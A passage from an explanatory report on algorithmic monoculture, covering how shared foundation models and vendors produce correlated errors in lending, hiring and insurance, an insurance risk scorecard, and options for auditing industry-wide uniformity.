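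A shared foundation model adds another common source of error. Suppose half of all possible foundation models lead to a 20% error rate on a certain applicant and the other half lead to none. Two lenders that pick foundation models separately will both misjudge the applicant 1% of the time, compared with 2% if they share one. Retraining only the final layer for each lender would not remove the difference. The paper offers proofs but no tests on real decisions, so it is unknown how often a second seed would help an actual applicant.

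### Whether several vendors help

Buying from different vendors should bring in different data and methods, but the benefit is limited because their models tend to make the same mistakes. At the average correlation found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, two models are equivalent to 1.44 independent ones, three are equivalent to 1.68, and no number of models is equivalent to more than 2.56. Adding a second vendor is therefore useful if its model is accurate enough, but adding a tenth makes almost no difference.

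Giving a hiring tool new information may help more than switching vendors. If two tools both read CVs, adding a work sample to one of them can reveal candidates both had missed. Hedden and Raghavan argue that competition encourages this, because a firm can hire good candidates whom its rivals' shared algorithm misses. They cite a proof that when firms freely choose between shared and independent rankings, the outcome is at least half as good as the best possible one. That rules out a complete collapse in hiring quality but still allows a large loss.

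### Scoring the risk in insurance

No single firm can see how much it adds to uniformity across its industry. The white paper's scorecard is meant to help insurers estimate their own contribution. An insurer rates itself from 0 to 5 on ten factors, multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the results and divides by five to get a score, with 100 the greatest risk. Model diversity, the spread of risks insured and market competition have the largest weights, at 14 each. The working party set the weights using expert opinion, simulations and a pilot study of underwriters.

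In its fictional example, an insurer has essentially one supplier of models to choose from. New suppliers then enter for 40% of its business, which cuts its rating on that factor from 5 to 3. A less varied set of risks offsets much of the gain, so the total falls only from 61.6 to 57.8.

The scorecard measures diversity within a firm, so an insurer that relies equally on three models gets the best possible rating for model diversity even if every competitor relies on the same three. The working party advises against using the scores for regulation or for comparing firms, because insurers would learn to improve their scores without reducing the risk. Publishing average scores could also create another peer benchmark, and insurers might adopt the same practices to match it.

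The working party therefore recommends monitoring the whole industry as well. It also suggests a stress test in which insurers work out what would happen if a major model had a serious flaw. Such a test could provide an estimate, before a hurricane hits, of how much protection model diversity offers.

### Who could audit a whole population of users

An audit of uniformity would follow the same organisations over time and measure whether their decisions grew more alike. To find shared errors, it would give many organisations' systems the same cases and count how often all of them failed. It would also need a comparison group and a way to account for cases that are hard for any system. Checking one client's model for accuracy or bias cannot detect growing similarity or shared errors.

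A vendor is in the best position to detect overlap among its clients' decisions because it holds all their records. The pymetrics study, for example, found overlaps that no employer could have seen alone. But a vendor has little commercial reason to publish evidence that its product makes clients alike, and it cannot see decisions made with a rival's product.

Financial regulators have some access to suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets supervisors oversee technology companies they designate as critical to finance. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Britain's rules for critical suppliers took effect in January 2025, but they apply to a company only once the Treasury designates it. Both regimes concentrate on keeping services running through outages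 and cyberattacks, but a credit model could run without interruption and still misjudge the same borrowers at every bank. However, regulators can demand information directly from designated suppliers, and an audit of shared errors would need that access.

Court-approved monitors are another possibility. The RealPage settlement has a monitor and the Agri Stats settlement would add another, but these monitors check that the companies obey the settlement terms. The white paper suggests a trusted third party, such as the insurance market Lloyd's, or a regulator.

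Any such body would hold the kind of confidential information that the safety zone was meant to keep from competitors. It could reduce the danger by having each vendor calculate how widely its clients' decisions vary and how often they all fail the same case, then publishing only those totals. To compare vendors, it could send the same invented job applications to all their systems. That would require no client records, but it would show only what the software recommends, so the auditor would still need employers' records to learn how often recruiters overrule the software.
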